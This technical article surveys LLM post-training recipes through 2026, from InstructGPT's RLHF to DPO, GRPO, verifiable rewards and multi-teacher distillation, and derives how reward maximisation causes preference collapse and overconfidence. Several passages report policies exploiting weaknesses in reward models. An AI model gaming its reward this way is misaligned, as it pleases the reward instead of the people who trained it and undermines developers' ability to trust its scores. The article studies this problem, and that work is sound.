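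Meta published more about its recipes than OpenAI did. *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert and Timbers, 2026) traces the changes from one recipe to the next. For Llama 2 (July 2023), Meta trained two reward models on human comparisons, one for helpfulness and one for safety. InstructGPT used a single score, which can't show whether an answer scored low because it was unhelpful or because it was unsafe. Meta also ran RLHF over several rounds, using PPO and a simpler method called rejection sampling. In rejection sampling, the model generates several answers to a prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developers fine-tune the model on the highest-scoring answer.

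Meta dropped reinforcement learning when training Llama 3 (July 2024). In each of six rounds, it used the reward model only to choose answers for supervised fine-tuning. It then applied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without consulting a reward model. DPO pursues the same objective as PPO with a KL penalty, but by a different method, which the next section derives. Lambert estimates that DPO achieves about 80% or more of the final performance and is far cheaper and simpler to run. He adds that reinforcement learning generally performs better in comparisons, though the evidence is mixed.

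### Programs that check the answer

Tülu 3 (November 2024) added a stage that needs no preference data. After SFT and DPO, the Allen Institute team ran a stage it named reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A program sets the reward by comparing the model's final answer to a maths problem with the known solution, or by running tests on its code. Even in the DPO stage, people supplied few of the judgments, because GPT-4o rated the answers.

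DeepSeek's R1 (January 2025) made RLVR the main part of the procedure. The company first trained R1-Zero from a base model by reinforcement learning alone. R1 went through a small round of SFT, reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, another round of SFT on selected outputs and a final round of reinforcement learning. In that final round, programs still checked answers to reasoning problems, while reward models scored answers to general prompts for helpfulness and harmlessness.

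DeepSeek used an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which does without PPO's value function. The model writes G answers to the same prompt, and each answer's advantage is its reward r relative to the group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Suppose that 4 of 16 answers are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25, so each right answer has an advantage of 1.68 and each wrong one −0.56. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. Teams therefore filter out prompts that are too easy or too hard.

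In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) work out a side effect of dividing by the group's standard deviation. A single success among 16 answers gets an advantage of 3.75, almost four times that of a success in an evenly split group. The advantage is the same whether the success beat the failures by a full point or by a tenth of a point of partial credit, so small grading errors can have as much influence as real solutions. They left the division out for a stage with a noisy reward.

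GRPO works with any score, including one from a reward model. The choice of algorithm is therefore separate from the choice of training signal, although people often associate PPO with RLHF and GRPO with RLVR.

According to Lambert, the main danger in RLHF is optimising the reward too far, since it is a learned stand-in for what people want. In RLVR, where the reward is exact, Lambert sees the main difficulty as getting the gains to carry over to other tasks. RLVR also has less need for a KL penalty because there is no reward model to exploit, and the experiments in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) used none. But a right-or-wrong reward does not depend on how confident the model was, and a later section covers its effects on confidence.

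Some models need only reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). JetBrains used it to train its Mellum 2 coding model because, according to the *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), a program could check the answer to every prompt. This avoided the need for a reward model, whose noise might have outweighed the useful signal. A general assistant can't be trained with RLVR alone, because no program can decide whether, for example, a condolence letter is good.

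For such tasks, many developers now have a language model judge answers against a rubric, which is a list of criteria. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes both approaches. Programs and a model together check answers to maths, coding and logic problems against known solutions. For helpfulness and safety, a model grades answers against detailed rubrics and reference answers. This grading doesn't require people to choose between two answers, though they may write the rubrics.

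### Specialists distilled into one model

The structure of the recipes also changed in 2026. Training one model on maths, coding, conversation and tool use at once tends to improve some skills while weakening others. Xiaomi addressed this with multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD), in which developers train a separate specialist model for each area and then train a single student model to imitate all of them.

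The student writes an answer to a prompt, say a coding problem, and the coding specialist computes the probability it would have given to each token that the student wrote. The advantage of a token y in context c is

$$\hat{A}_t = \log \pi_T(y_t \mid c_t) - \log \pi_S(y_t \mid c_t),$$

where π_T is the teacher and π_S the student. If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.8, the advantage is 0.47 and the token becomes more likely. If the teacher gives it 0.1, the advantage is −1.61 and the token becomes less likely. Where the two agree, nothing changes. Every token gets its own feedback, whereas a reward model or a checking program gives one score to the whole answer.

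After distillation, MiMo-V2-Flash scored 94.1 on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, up from 89.3 and slightly above its best teacher. Its score for creative writing on Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended answers, fell from 90.1 to 86.2.

Other developers soon took up the method. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), distillation from more than ten teachers entirely replaced the stage in which DeepSeek had mixed different kinds of reinforcement learning. NVIDIA also distilled from more than ten teachers, in two rounds, for *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026). The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) lists twelve teachers, and *Motif 3* (2026) lists seven. The Motif team switched off rewards from automated checkers during distillation, so the student learned only from its teachers.

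Lambert and Timbers list GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and MAI-Thinking-1 among the 2026 models that don't use MOPD. It may not be necessary, since *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a finding that well-tuned distillation on fixed data matches MOPD, and that simply merging the specialists' weights recovers most of the gains. Lambert and Timbers suggest that one reason MOPD is popular is that separate groups can each build a specialist.

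Distillation matters for calibration because the student copies the teacher's probabilities as well as its answers. If preference training has made the teacher overconfident, the student may well become overconfident too, even if it is never trained with a reward model. The Solar Open 2 team says that its objective concentrates the student on "the teacher's high-confidence continuations", and considers this an advantage for transferring skills.

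### Where preferences enter the 2026 recipes

The final model now often learns human preferences from one of several teacher models. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes an "alignment teacher" that NVIDIA trained for the larger model, mainly by RLHF and partly on newly collected preference data. This teacher handled 20% of the prompts in the first stage of distillation and 30% in the second. NVIDIA calls it "well calibrated with human preferences", which means that it matches what people prefer, not that its confidence is accurate.

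The reward model has changed too. In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA uses a generative reward model, a language model that reasons in writing about two answers before scoring them, instead of a network that outputs a single number. Its training data included votes by visitors to a public chatbot comparison site. NVIDIA cites several studies in which generative reward models generalised better than Bradley–Terry models and were harder to exploit.

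Reward models can still be exploited. The Nemotron 3 Ultra team observed that larger and more capable policies increasingly exploited weaknesses in the reward model, especially when that model was smaller. Generative reward models helped, but "substantial failure cases" remained, so NVIDIA built a new generative reward model from Ultra. It then ran RLHF several times, looking for weaknesses after each run and collecting data to address them.

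RLHF can also damage other skills at this scale. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) tested RLHF on answers with and without written reasoning. Training on both kinds slightly improved some benchmark scores but made the model significantly worse at following instructions, so the team applied RLHF only to answers with reasoning.

NVIDIA also combined RLHF with training that rewards a model for declining to answer when it is unsure. On a test of how well models avoid inventing answers, Nemotron 3 Ultra scored 4.8 after SFT, 46.3 after RLVR and 78.7 after distillation. As with InstructGPT's "I have no comment" replies, these scores don't show that the model declined the right questions, though NVIDIA did adjust the reward during training to balance accuracy against invented answers.

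DeepSeek moved further from the original method. Its V4 report describes RLHF as the traditional approach to tasks that are hard to check, and says the company no longer uses reward models that output a single number. Instead, the policy itself judges answers against rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its writing. DeepSeek says this takes only a minimal set of human annotations. For *GLM-5* (2026), the developers combined fixed rules with two kinds of reward model. They also brought back answers written by human experts, as examples of style, to make the model sound less like a machine.

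### Rufus-Air: RLHF as the last of eight stages

Chang and colleagues at Amazon published Rufus-Air in September 2026 as a recipe others could reproduce. They started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open base model with 106 billion parameters. The first stage was SFT on 9 million examples, compared with about 13,000 for InstructGPT. Six stages of reinforcement learning followed, for reasoning, coding, instruction following, general tool use, coding agents and web search, and then a final stage of RLHF.

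The order of the stages reflects how easily a model can exploit each reward. Programs that check maths and code are hard to exploit, so the stages that use them came early. A learned reward for open-ended answers is much easier to exploit, and putting it at the end limits how long the policy trains against it. The team wanted this final stage because answers had been growing longer through the earlier stages without becoming more useful, and because no earlier stage had checked the final text for harmful or incoherent content.

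The reinforcement learning for Rufus-Air used GRPO with a penalty for long answers, and its rewards came from Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, an existing open reward model. Chang and colleagues collected no human feedback, but they define RLHF as reinforcement learning against a learned reward model, so they can still use the name.

They considered prompts from three public datasets. Training on the unfiltered prompts from Anthropic's HH-RLHF made the model noticeably worse at other tasks, especially coding and instruction following. Prompts from HelpSteer3, a more varied dataset, were too hard for the reward model to score reliably. The reward rose slowly while scientific reasoning and instruction following declined. Prompts about using tools or meeting complex constraints were also too hard to score reliably.

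The team settled on a filtered version of HH-RLHF that excluded every example with a missing, empty or otherwise degenerate response. This left 75,815 of 112,052 prompts. The dataset's existing responses were not used in training, so the filter presumably helped because broken responses tend to accompany poor prompts. The table gives the team's measurements before and after the final stage.

| Benchmark | Before RLHF | After RLHF |
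|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard v2, hard prompts | 83.1 | 89.1 |
| Arena-Hard v2, creative writing | 38.6 | 53.0 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 80.0 | 80.7 |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 85.0 | 83.75 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 90.0 | 90.0 |

Scores rose on the two tests of open-ended answers and barely moved on the others. The final model still trailed the official GLM-4.5-Air release in creative writing, 53.0 to 60.3. The Arena-Hard figures are win rates judged by Claude Sonnet 4, so one model supplied the reward and another measured the improvement.

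It is harder to tell whether the filter fully protected coding, because the before-and-after scores don't include a coding test. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the model scored 67.8 after the coding-agent stage and 65.6 at the end, but some or all of that drop may come from the web search stage in between. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming puzzles, the model scored slightly higher at the end than after the coding-agent stage.

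None of the team's benchmarks measures calibration, but its statistics suggest that the reward model may be overconfident. On the filtered HH-RLHF data, the preferred responses scored 4.2 points higher on average than the rejected ones. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, that gap implies that about 98% of judges would choose the preferred response, whereas Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed only 73% of the time. The comparison is rough, because an average is a poor guide to any single pair and the two groups judged different texts. Still, a reward model that scored modest preferences as near-certainties would push a policy towards one kind of answer much harder than people's choices justify.

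### Is RLHF still the standard?

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale call RLHF "the dominant paradigm for alignment" and say that most providers depend on it heavily. They cite other papers for this and did not survey current recipes themselves. DeepSeek's account of V4 is the best evidence that RLHF has instead been replaced. The table sorts the recipes by what each one used.

| Recipe | PPO with a reward model trained on human choices | Other training on preferences or judged quality | Reinforcement learning on checked answers |
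|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (2022) | Yes | None | No |
| Llama 2 (2023) | Yes | Rejection sampling | No |
| Llama 3 (2024) | No | Rejection sampling and DPO | No |
| Tülu 3 (2024) | No | DPO, with a model as judge | Yes |
| DeepSeek R1 (2025) | No | Reward models in the last round | Yes |
| Mellum 2 (2026) | No | None in reinforcement learning | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V4 (2026) | No | Policy judges answers by rubrics | Yes |
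| Nemotron 3.5 Super (2026) | No | Generative reward model, for one teacher | Yes |
| Rufus-Air (2026) | No | Open reward model, in the last stage | Yes |

If "RLHF" means PPO against a reward model trained on human comparisons, developers of open models have largely replaced it. None of the 2026 recipes in the table uses that combination. This definition is the closest to Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's, so their claim, taken literally, is out of date for these models.

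RLHF is still common if the term means any training on preferences, and it is fair to call it standard as one stage among many. DeepSeek-V4 is a borderline case, because grading by rubric has a similar purpose to preference training but involves few human choices. Mellum 2 is a clear exception, though a coding model needs preference training less than a general assistant does. Lambert judged in March 2026 that human preferences "haven't gone away" but are developing much more slowly than other methods and get less of the industry's attention.

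Some writers use "RLHF" for all training after the base model, which is now misleading. RLHF was one of eight stages in Rufus-Air. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) concludes that progress increasingly depends on how developers combine stages, and less on any single objective. If a 2026 model is overconfident, its RLHF stage is only one of several possible causes. Results from a 2023 model trained with PPO on human choices may also not hold for a student model distilled from a dozen specialist models.

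All of this evidence comes from models whose developers publish their recipes. Lambert and Timbers say that closed recipes in 2024 used many stages of RLHF, but there is much less public evidence about the current models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale concede that there is "little transparency about the process" among providers. Chang and colleagues complain that even reports on open models often read like system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks, and leave out the details another team would need. The open recipes don't show how much human comparison goes into the most widely used chatbots, or at what stage.

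## What reward maximisation does to a model's probabilities

Training recipes in 2026 get their rewards from many sources, but most still include a stage that raises the average score of the model's answers. A model does best at next-token prediction when its probabilities match how often each continuation occurs, but it maximises its score by always giving the highest-scoring answer. A penalty for moving away from the starting model weakens the push towards a single answer. At the usual settings, though, training can still make the model almost certain to give an answer that 70% of raters prefer.

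### Log loss and expected reward

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, A and B, and A follows in 70% of cases. In next-token prediction, the average loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 0.7, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 1.

Now suppose that the answers have rewards r_A and r_B instead, and that the model gives A a probability of p. The expected reward is

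$$p\,r_A + (1-p)\,r_B = r_B + p\,(r_A - r_B),$$

which is a straight line in p. If A scores higher than B by any amount, every increase in p raises the expected reward, and the maximum is at p = 1. The size of the gap changes how steep the line is but not where it peaks. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, give the example of a prompt where 51% of raters prefer one answer and 49% the other. A reward model that reflected this split perfectly would score the first answer slightly higher, and a policy that maximised the reward alone would never give the second.

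The reward model still captures how much raters disagree, because it is trained with log loss. If 70% of raters prefer A to B, the loss is lowest when σ(r_A − r_B) = 0.7, so the reward gap r_A − r_B is ln(7/3), or about 0.85. The gap would be 0.04 for a 51% preference and 2.2 for a 90% preference. In all three cases, a policy that only maximises reward would always choose A over B.

Favouring the best answer is often sensible. Suppose that on questions of a certain kind, A is right 70% of the time and B is right the other 30%. A model that answers A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time is right on 58% of attempts (0.7² + 0.3²), while a model that always answers A is right on 70%. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example, in which developers want a model to know about a misconception that half of people believe, but not to assert it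 in half of its answers.

A model can give the best answer every time without assigning it a probability near 1. If it assigns answer A a probability of 0.7, whoever runs it can set the temperature to zero and always get A, and the 0.7 still indicates how often that answer will be right. If training has pushed the probability to 0.9999, the model still gives A, but the probability no longer indicates how often A will be right.

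The model's probabilities also stop being forecasts of what people would do. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared how well base and aligned models predict human choices in strategic games. In games with several rounds, where people retaliate and return favours, the base models outperformed the aligned ones by nearly 10 to 1. The aligned models did better on one-shot textbook games and on lotteries, where people follow theory more closely.

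Reward maximisation can even favour one of two equally good answers. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, show that when training follows the exact gradient of the expected reward, each answer's logit rises at a rate equal to its probability times its advantage (its reward minus the average reward). Suppose two good answers, each with a reward of 1, have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, and a bad answer with a reward of 0 has a probability of 0.2. The average reward is 0.8, so both good answers have an advantage of 0.2. Their logits rise at rates of 0.10 and 0.06, so the more common good answer becomes even more likely relative to the other. Sinha and colleagues call the resulting collapse inevitable, but it occurs only if there is a worse answer. If all answers had the same reward, every advantage would be zero and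 the exact gradient would change nothing.

### The optimum with a KL penalty

In practice, developers usually add the KL penalty. For a single prompt, and without InstructGPT's extra term for pretraining text, the policy π then maximises

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left[r(y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\right],$$

where π_ref is the model that training started from. This problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues take from earlier work and derive in full. The derivation starts by defining a new distribution:

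$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this definition for the reward gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β log Z. When one puts this expression into J, π_ref cancels:

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi^*(y)}.$$

The first term does not depend on π. The sum in the second term is the KL divergence between π and π*, which is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. J is therefore highest when π equals π*.

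So the best policy multiplies each answer's old probability by exp(r/β) and rescales the results. For two answers, this means

$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B)} \times e^{(r_A - r_B)/\beta}.$$

Two answers with equal rewards keep their original probability ratio. When the rewards differ, the change in that ratio depends on the difference in reward divided by β, and β is usually small.

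### From a 70% preference to near-certainty

Suppose again that 70% of raters prefer A to B, so the reward gap is log(7/3). If the starting model gives A a probability of 0.6 and B 0.4, the odds of A are 1.5 to 1. With β = 1, training multiplies these odds by 7/3, which gives odds of 3.5 to 1 and a probability of 0.78 for A. With β = 0.1, it multiplies them by (7/3)¹⁰, or about 4,784, and A's probability rises to 0.9999. With InstructGPT's β of 0.02, the odds would rise by a factor of 2.5 × 10¹⁸.

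The table shows the optimum for other levels of agreement among raters when the starting model is evenly split between the two answers.

| Raters who prefer A | Reward gap | P(A) at β = 1 | P(A) at β = 0.1 | P(A) at β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.88 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.99996 |
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.98 | above 0.999999 |
| 70% | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.9998 | above 0.999999 |

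If the starting model gives the answers equal probability and β = 1, the policy reproduces the raters' split exactly. Using a smaller β is equivalent to sampling from that split at a temperature of β. Rafailov and colleagues set β to 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summaries. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) gives the usual range as 0.01 to 0.1.

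Slocum and colleagues explain the distortion by splitting the KL penalty into two parts, both weighted by β. One part rewards entropy, which is highest when the policy spreads its probability evenly. The other rewards answers to which the starting model gave high probability. The entropy of a choice between two answers is at most log 2, or 0.69, so at β = 0.02 entropy adds at most 0.014 points to the policy's score, while switching from B to A adds 0.85. Entropy counts as much as reward only at β = 1, where maximising the sum of the two produces the preferences that the reward model learned.

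Developers cannot set β to 1 and start from a model that gives every text equal probability, because such a model produces gibberish. Xiao and colleagues tried the closest equivalent by dropping the starting model from the objective and giving entropy a weight of 1. With OPT-1.3B, a small model from Meta, the typical token in the resulting answers had a probability of about 1 in 2,300, compared with about 1 in 7 after standard RLHF. The damage was much smaller with Llama-2-7B, though some of its answers were still not natural sentences.

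### Preference collapse

Xiao and colleagues call it "preference collapse" when a minority's preferences have almost no effect on a trained model. A small β is one cause. They calculate that at β = 0.1, any answer that more than 70% of raters prefer gets a probability above 0.99.

A strong penalty for moving away from the starting model preserves that model's bias, while a weak one exaggerates the majority's preference. Suppose the starting model gives A a probability of 0.99 and B 0.01, but 70% of raters prefer B. If the penalty's weight, β, is 1, the odds of A over B fall from 99:1 to about 42:1, so the policy still chooses A 98% of the time. If β is 0.1, the odds fall to about 1:48, and the policy chooses B 98% of the time, although only 70% of raters prefer it.

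Such lopsided starting points are common. Xiao and colleagues sampled two answers to each prompt from their starting models and compared the answers' probabilities. One answer usually had nearly all of the pair's combined probability, whereas the reward model's preferences between the same answers were much more evenly spread. They suspect that the lopsided probabilities come from differences in length. If every token has a probability of 0.8, a 50-token answer is about nine times as likely as a 60-token one.

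Slocum and colleagues express the effect of β as a proposition about two outcomes. If a fraction p of raters prefer answer y to the alternative, the optimal policy satisfies

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,p^{1/\beta}.$$

The proof takes two steps. First, log loss makes the reward model match the raters' preferences, so exp(r) is proportional to p. Second, substituting this into the optimum turns exp(r/β) into p^(1/β). The exponent is 10 at β = 0.1 and 100 at β = 0.01. An answer that 80% of people prefer therefore gets a probability of 99.9999% at β = 0.1.

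The result extends to more than two answers if a single set of scores can account for people's choices. In that case, p is the share of people who like an answer best. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and training, 15% a universal basic income and 10% tax cuts. If the model starts with equal probability on each answer and β = 0.1, the formula gives the minimum wage 99.996% of the probability. None of the four answers is wrong, but a user who asked the model many times would hardly ever see the three less popular ones.

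*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to argue that a KL penalty prevents collapse. The exponential is never zero, so every answer that the starting model could give keeps some probability. This rules out only a probability of exactly zero, and an answer with a probability of one in a million is still unlikely to appear in a typical number of samples.

Some of this concentration may also be useful. Raters disagree 37% of the time in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, and Slocum and colleagues note that much of this is probably random error rather than real differences in taste. Where it is, exaggerating the majority's choice helps cancel out individual mistakes, as a majority vote would. Xiao and colleagues likewise want the model's probabilities to match raters' preferences only on prompts where the answer depends on opinion or taste. But a single label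 is not enough to tell whether a dissenting rater made a mistake or wanted something else.

### Direct preference optimisation

The same formula leads to DPO, the method that Meta used for Llama 3. Rafailov and colleagues start from the optimum solved for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x).$$

In practice Z(x) is too expensive to compute, because it is a sum over every possible answer to the prompt x. But the Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards, and Z(x) is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels. The probability that the preferred answer y_w beats the rejected answer y_l becomes σ(m). Leaving out the prompt x for brevity,

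$$m = \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}\right).$$

The margin m measures how far training has shifted the odds towards the preferred answer. DPO adjusts the policy to minimise the average of −log σ(m) over the dataset's pairs. Ouyang and colleagues used the same loss for their reward model, but DPO uses the language model's own probabilities in place of a separate score. DPO needs no sampling during training. If DPO reaches its ideal optimum, it produces the same policy as RLHF with the same β, and so exaggerates preferences to the same degree.

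The policy starts as a copy of π_ref, so every margin begins at zero. The table shows how the loss changes as a margin grows. The steeper the loss curve, the more strongly training still pushes for a wider margin.

| Margin m | Loss | Slope | Change in odds at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | −0.50 | none |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.27 | 22,000 times |
| 3 | 0.049 | −0.047 | 10¹³ times |
| 5 | 0.007 | −0.007 | 5 × 10²¹ times |

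At a margin of 1, the policy has already made the preferred answer 22,000 times more likely relative to the rejected one, and the slope is still more than half its starting value. The slope shrinks as the margin grows, but Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Alignment Paradox* that it never reaches zero at any finite margin. They conclude that DPO drives margins towards infinity, including on facts the model never learned, and propose a cap on the margin, which a later section covers.

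Their conclusion holds only for pairs whose labels all agree. If 70 of 100 raters prefer y_w, the average loss is −0.7 log σ(m) − 0.3 log σ(−m), which is lowest at a margin of 0.85. With β = 0.1, that margin again multiplies the odds by 4,784. So DPO has a finite, though still extreme, target when a pair's labels disagree. When only one person has judged a pair, as with most of InstructGPT's comparisons, the target for that pair taken alone is infinite. Labels on similar pairs can limit how far the model moves towards that target, because all pairs share the same parameters.

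The loss depends only on the ratio between the two answers' probabilities, so the margin can widen because the rejected answer becomes less likely, even if the preferred one doesn't become more likely. The lost probability then moves to texts that nobody compared.

Huang and colleagues contrast DPO with supervised fine-tuning, which pushes a token's probability up less strongly as it approaches 1. People phrase the same thing in different ways, so the typical probability of a token in ordinary text stays between about 0.60 and 0.85. But the difference between the two methods comes more from the data than from the loss. Repeated supervised training on one fixed set of answers also rewards ever greater certainty about them, and InstructGPT's SFT models went through their training data 16 times.

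### Real training stops short of the optimum

As Xiao and colleagues state, the formula assumes that the policy can represent any distribution over answers and that training finds the best one. Neither assumption holds for a real model, and we should not expect InstructGPT's odds to have risen by a factor of 10¹⁸ after about eight attempts at each prompt. Developers also stop training early, partly to keep the policy from exploiting errors in the reward model. Xiao and colleagues accept that stopping early limits the bias but point out that the target is still biased, so further training moves the policy towards it.

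Huang and colleagues observed that a model can become more certain slowly during training. They trained Mistral-7B with DPO for ten passes over the data and measured the gap between the two highest logits at the first token of its answers to factual questions. The average gap grew from 3.61 after one pass, which is often all that developers make, to 4.51 after ten. These gaps correspond to odds of about 37 to 1 and 91 to 1 in favour of the top token. The gap did not grow in this way for Qwen3-8B, which was much less certain at the start.

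Limited models can also end up worse than the formula suggests. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes experiments with very simple models that choose each token based only on the previous one. Training with a reward for valid outputs and a KL penalty made nearly all outputs valid, but for all eight random starting models, entropy fell towards zero and the policy moved away from the target distribution. Policies of the same kind could have come much closer to the target, but the closest by one measure produced valid outputs only 43% of the time.

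The scale of the rewards matters as much as β, because only their ratio enters the formula. If the gaps between a reward model's scores were ten times too small, a β of 0.1 would correct them exactly. Xiao and colleagues raise this possibility and suggest that β may sometimes help calibrate a flawed reward model. If a reward model has overfitted its data, the gaps would instead be too large, and a small β would exaggerate them further. The value of β alone therefore doesn't indicate how overconfident a trained model will be.

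### From preferences to facts

All of this concerns answers that raters compared, but researchers usually measure calibration on factual multiple-choice questions. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* that preference collapse carries over to these questions. They say that a model that has learned to favour one answer in each training pair also puts nearly all its probability on one of the options A to D, whether or not that option is correct.

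This is a hypothesis about generalisation and does not follow from the formula. If a reward model gave all four letters the same score, the optimal policy would keep their relative probabilities unchanged, and a calibrated base model would stay calibrated. If raters knew the right answer and always preferred it, the policy would become certain and correct. The formula predicts overconfidence only where rewards favour an answer more strongly than the evidence justifies. Some other mechanism would have to extend that overconfidence to questions unlike any in the preference data.

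According to Huang and colleagues, a model that lacks the relevant facts can still lower the DPO loss by enlarging its final logits. Larger logits sharpen any distribution, just as a lower temperature does. Because the model uses the same parameters for every prompt, this sharpening could extend beyond the training prompts.

Slocum and colleagues varied the weight on entropy during preference training and measured calibration on two multiple-choice benchmarks, TruthfulQA and MMLU. The standard DPO model was less well calibrated than the model it started from, and calibration improved as the weight on entropy rose, with little change in accuracy. This would be expected if giving entropy too little weight caused the overconfidence, but it isn't proof, because flattening an overconfident model's probabilities tends to improve its calibration whatever the cause.

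## Answer probabilities before and after alignment training

Researchers have looked for this overconfidence mainly in multiple-choice exams, where a model answers with one letter and the probability of that letter serves as its confidence. Anthropic published an early comparison of models before and after alignment training in 2022, and OpenAI published the best-known one in 2023. In both, a well-calibrated base model became poorly calibrated. Those models are now several generations old, and developers have released few comparable figures since. People disagree about whether the models lost information about their own uncertainty or their probabilities came to mean something else.

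### Anthropic's base models and RLHF policy

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested four Anthropic base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a question, a list of options labelled (A), (B), (C) and so on, and the word "Answer:". The team took the model's probability for each label as its confidence in that option. The questions came from all the multiple-choice tasks in BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, and from four other benchmarks, including TruthfulQA and MMLU, which has exam questions in 57 subjects.

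Calibration improved with model size in almost all cases, and the largest models were well calibrated on all these benchmarks. Even on LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning that was difficult for them, their probabilities roughly matched how often they were right. Across the BIG-bench tasks, there was no noticeable correlation between accuracy and calibration.

But the results depended heavily on the question format. The prompt had to list the options before the model chose one, because otherwise the model would divide its probability among different wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president". Worked examples in the prompt also helped. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration much worse. Even the 52-billion-parameter model chose that option too rarely, and it still did so when given 20 worked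 examples.

Kadavath and colleagues also tested a policy that Anthropic had trained from these base models, using RLHF to make it helpful and harmless. They described this as a quick experiment, since their paper was mainly about base models. The policy's probabilities looked "very miscalibrated", which did not surprise them because reinforcement learning tends to concentrate a model's predictions on whatever earns the most reward. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2.5 largely fixed the calibration on three evaluations.

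A temperature of 2.5 raises every probability to the power of 0.4 and rescales the results to add up to one. If the policy gives option A a probability of 0.97 and each of three other options 0.01, the adjustment changes these to 0.68 and 0.11. If A starts at 0.70 and the others at 0.10, A ends at 0.42 and the others at 0.19. A remains the most probable option in both cases, and its probability is still higher in the first.

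The formula for the optimal policy with a KL penalty suggests one way in which such a simple distortion could arise. If the reward for each option rises in proportion to the logarithm of the probability that the starting model gave it, then

$$r(y) = 1.5\,\beta\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \quad\Rightarrow\quad \pi^*(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta} = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{2.5}.$$

A temperature of 2.5 would undo this exactly and recover the starting model's probabilities. Rewards could behave roughly like this if raters preferred true answers and the starting model already gave true answers higher probabilities. Rewards that depended on something unrelated to truth could reorder the options, which no temperature could reverse. If training enlarged the logits generally, as Huang and colleagues proposed for DPO, a temperature could reverse that too. A successful temperature repair is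 therefore better evidence of the distortion's shape than of its cause.

Kadavath and colleagues warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that changing the temperature could not fix. They also cited an earlier Anthropic result in which RLHF policies scored much like a base model at a lower temperature on tests of gender bias. That fits InstructGPT's results on sentence pairs, where the PPO model without the pretraining term had lower entropy than GPT-3.

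### GPT-4

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) includes calibration plots for the model before and after post-training. Both plots use the same subset of MMLU and treat the model's probabilities for the letters A to D as its confidence. The base model had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.007, and the post-trained model, labelled "ppo", had an ECE of 0.074. OpenAI wrote in the caption that post-training "hurts calibration significantly".

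OpenAI seems to have calculated its ECE of 0.074 differently from other papers, which may make it look small by comparison. The plots include the model's confidence in all four options for each question, whereas researchers often count only the option the model chose. For example, a model might give its top option a probability of 0.95 but be right only 80% of the time, a gap of 0.15. The other three options would share the remaining probability of 0.05 but be right 20% of the time between them, a gap of about 0.05 each. The average gap over all four options would be 0.075. If OpenAI's printed ECE also covers every option, the corresponding error for chosen answers alone would be about 0.15.

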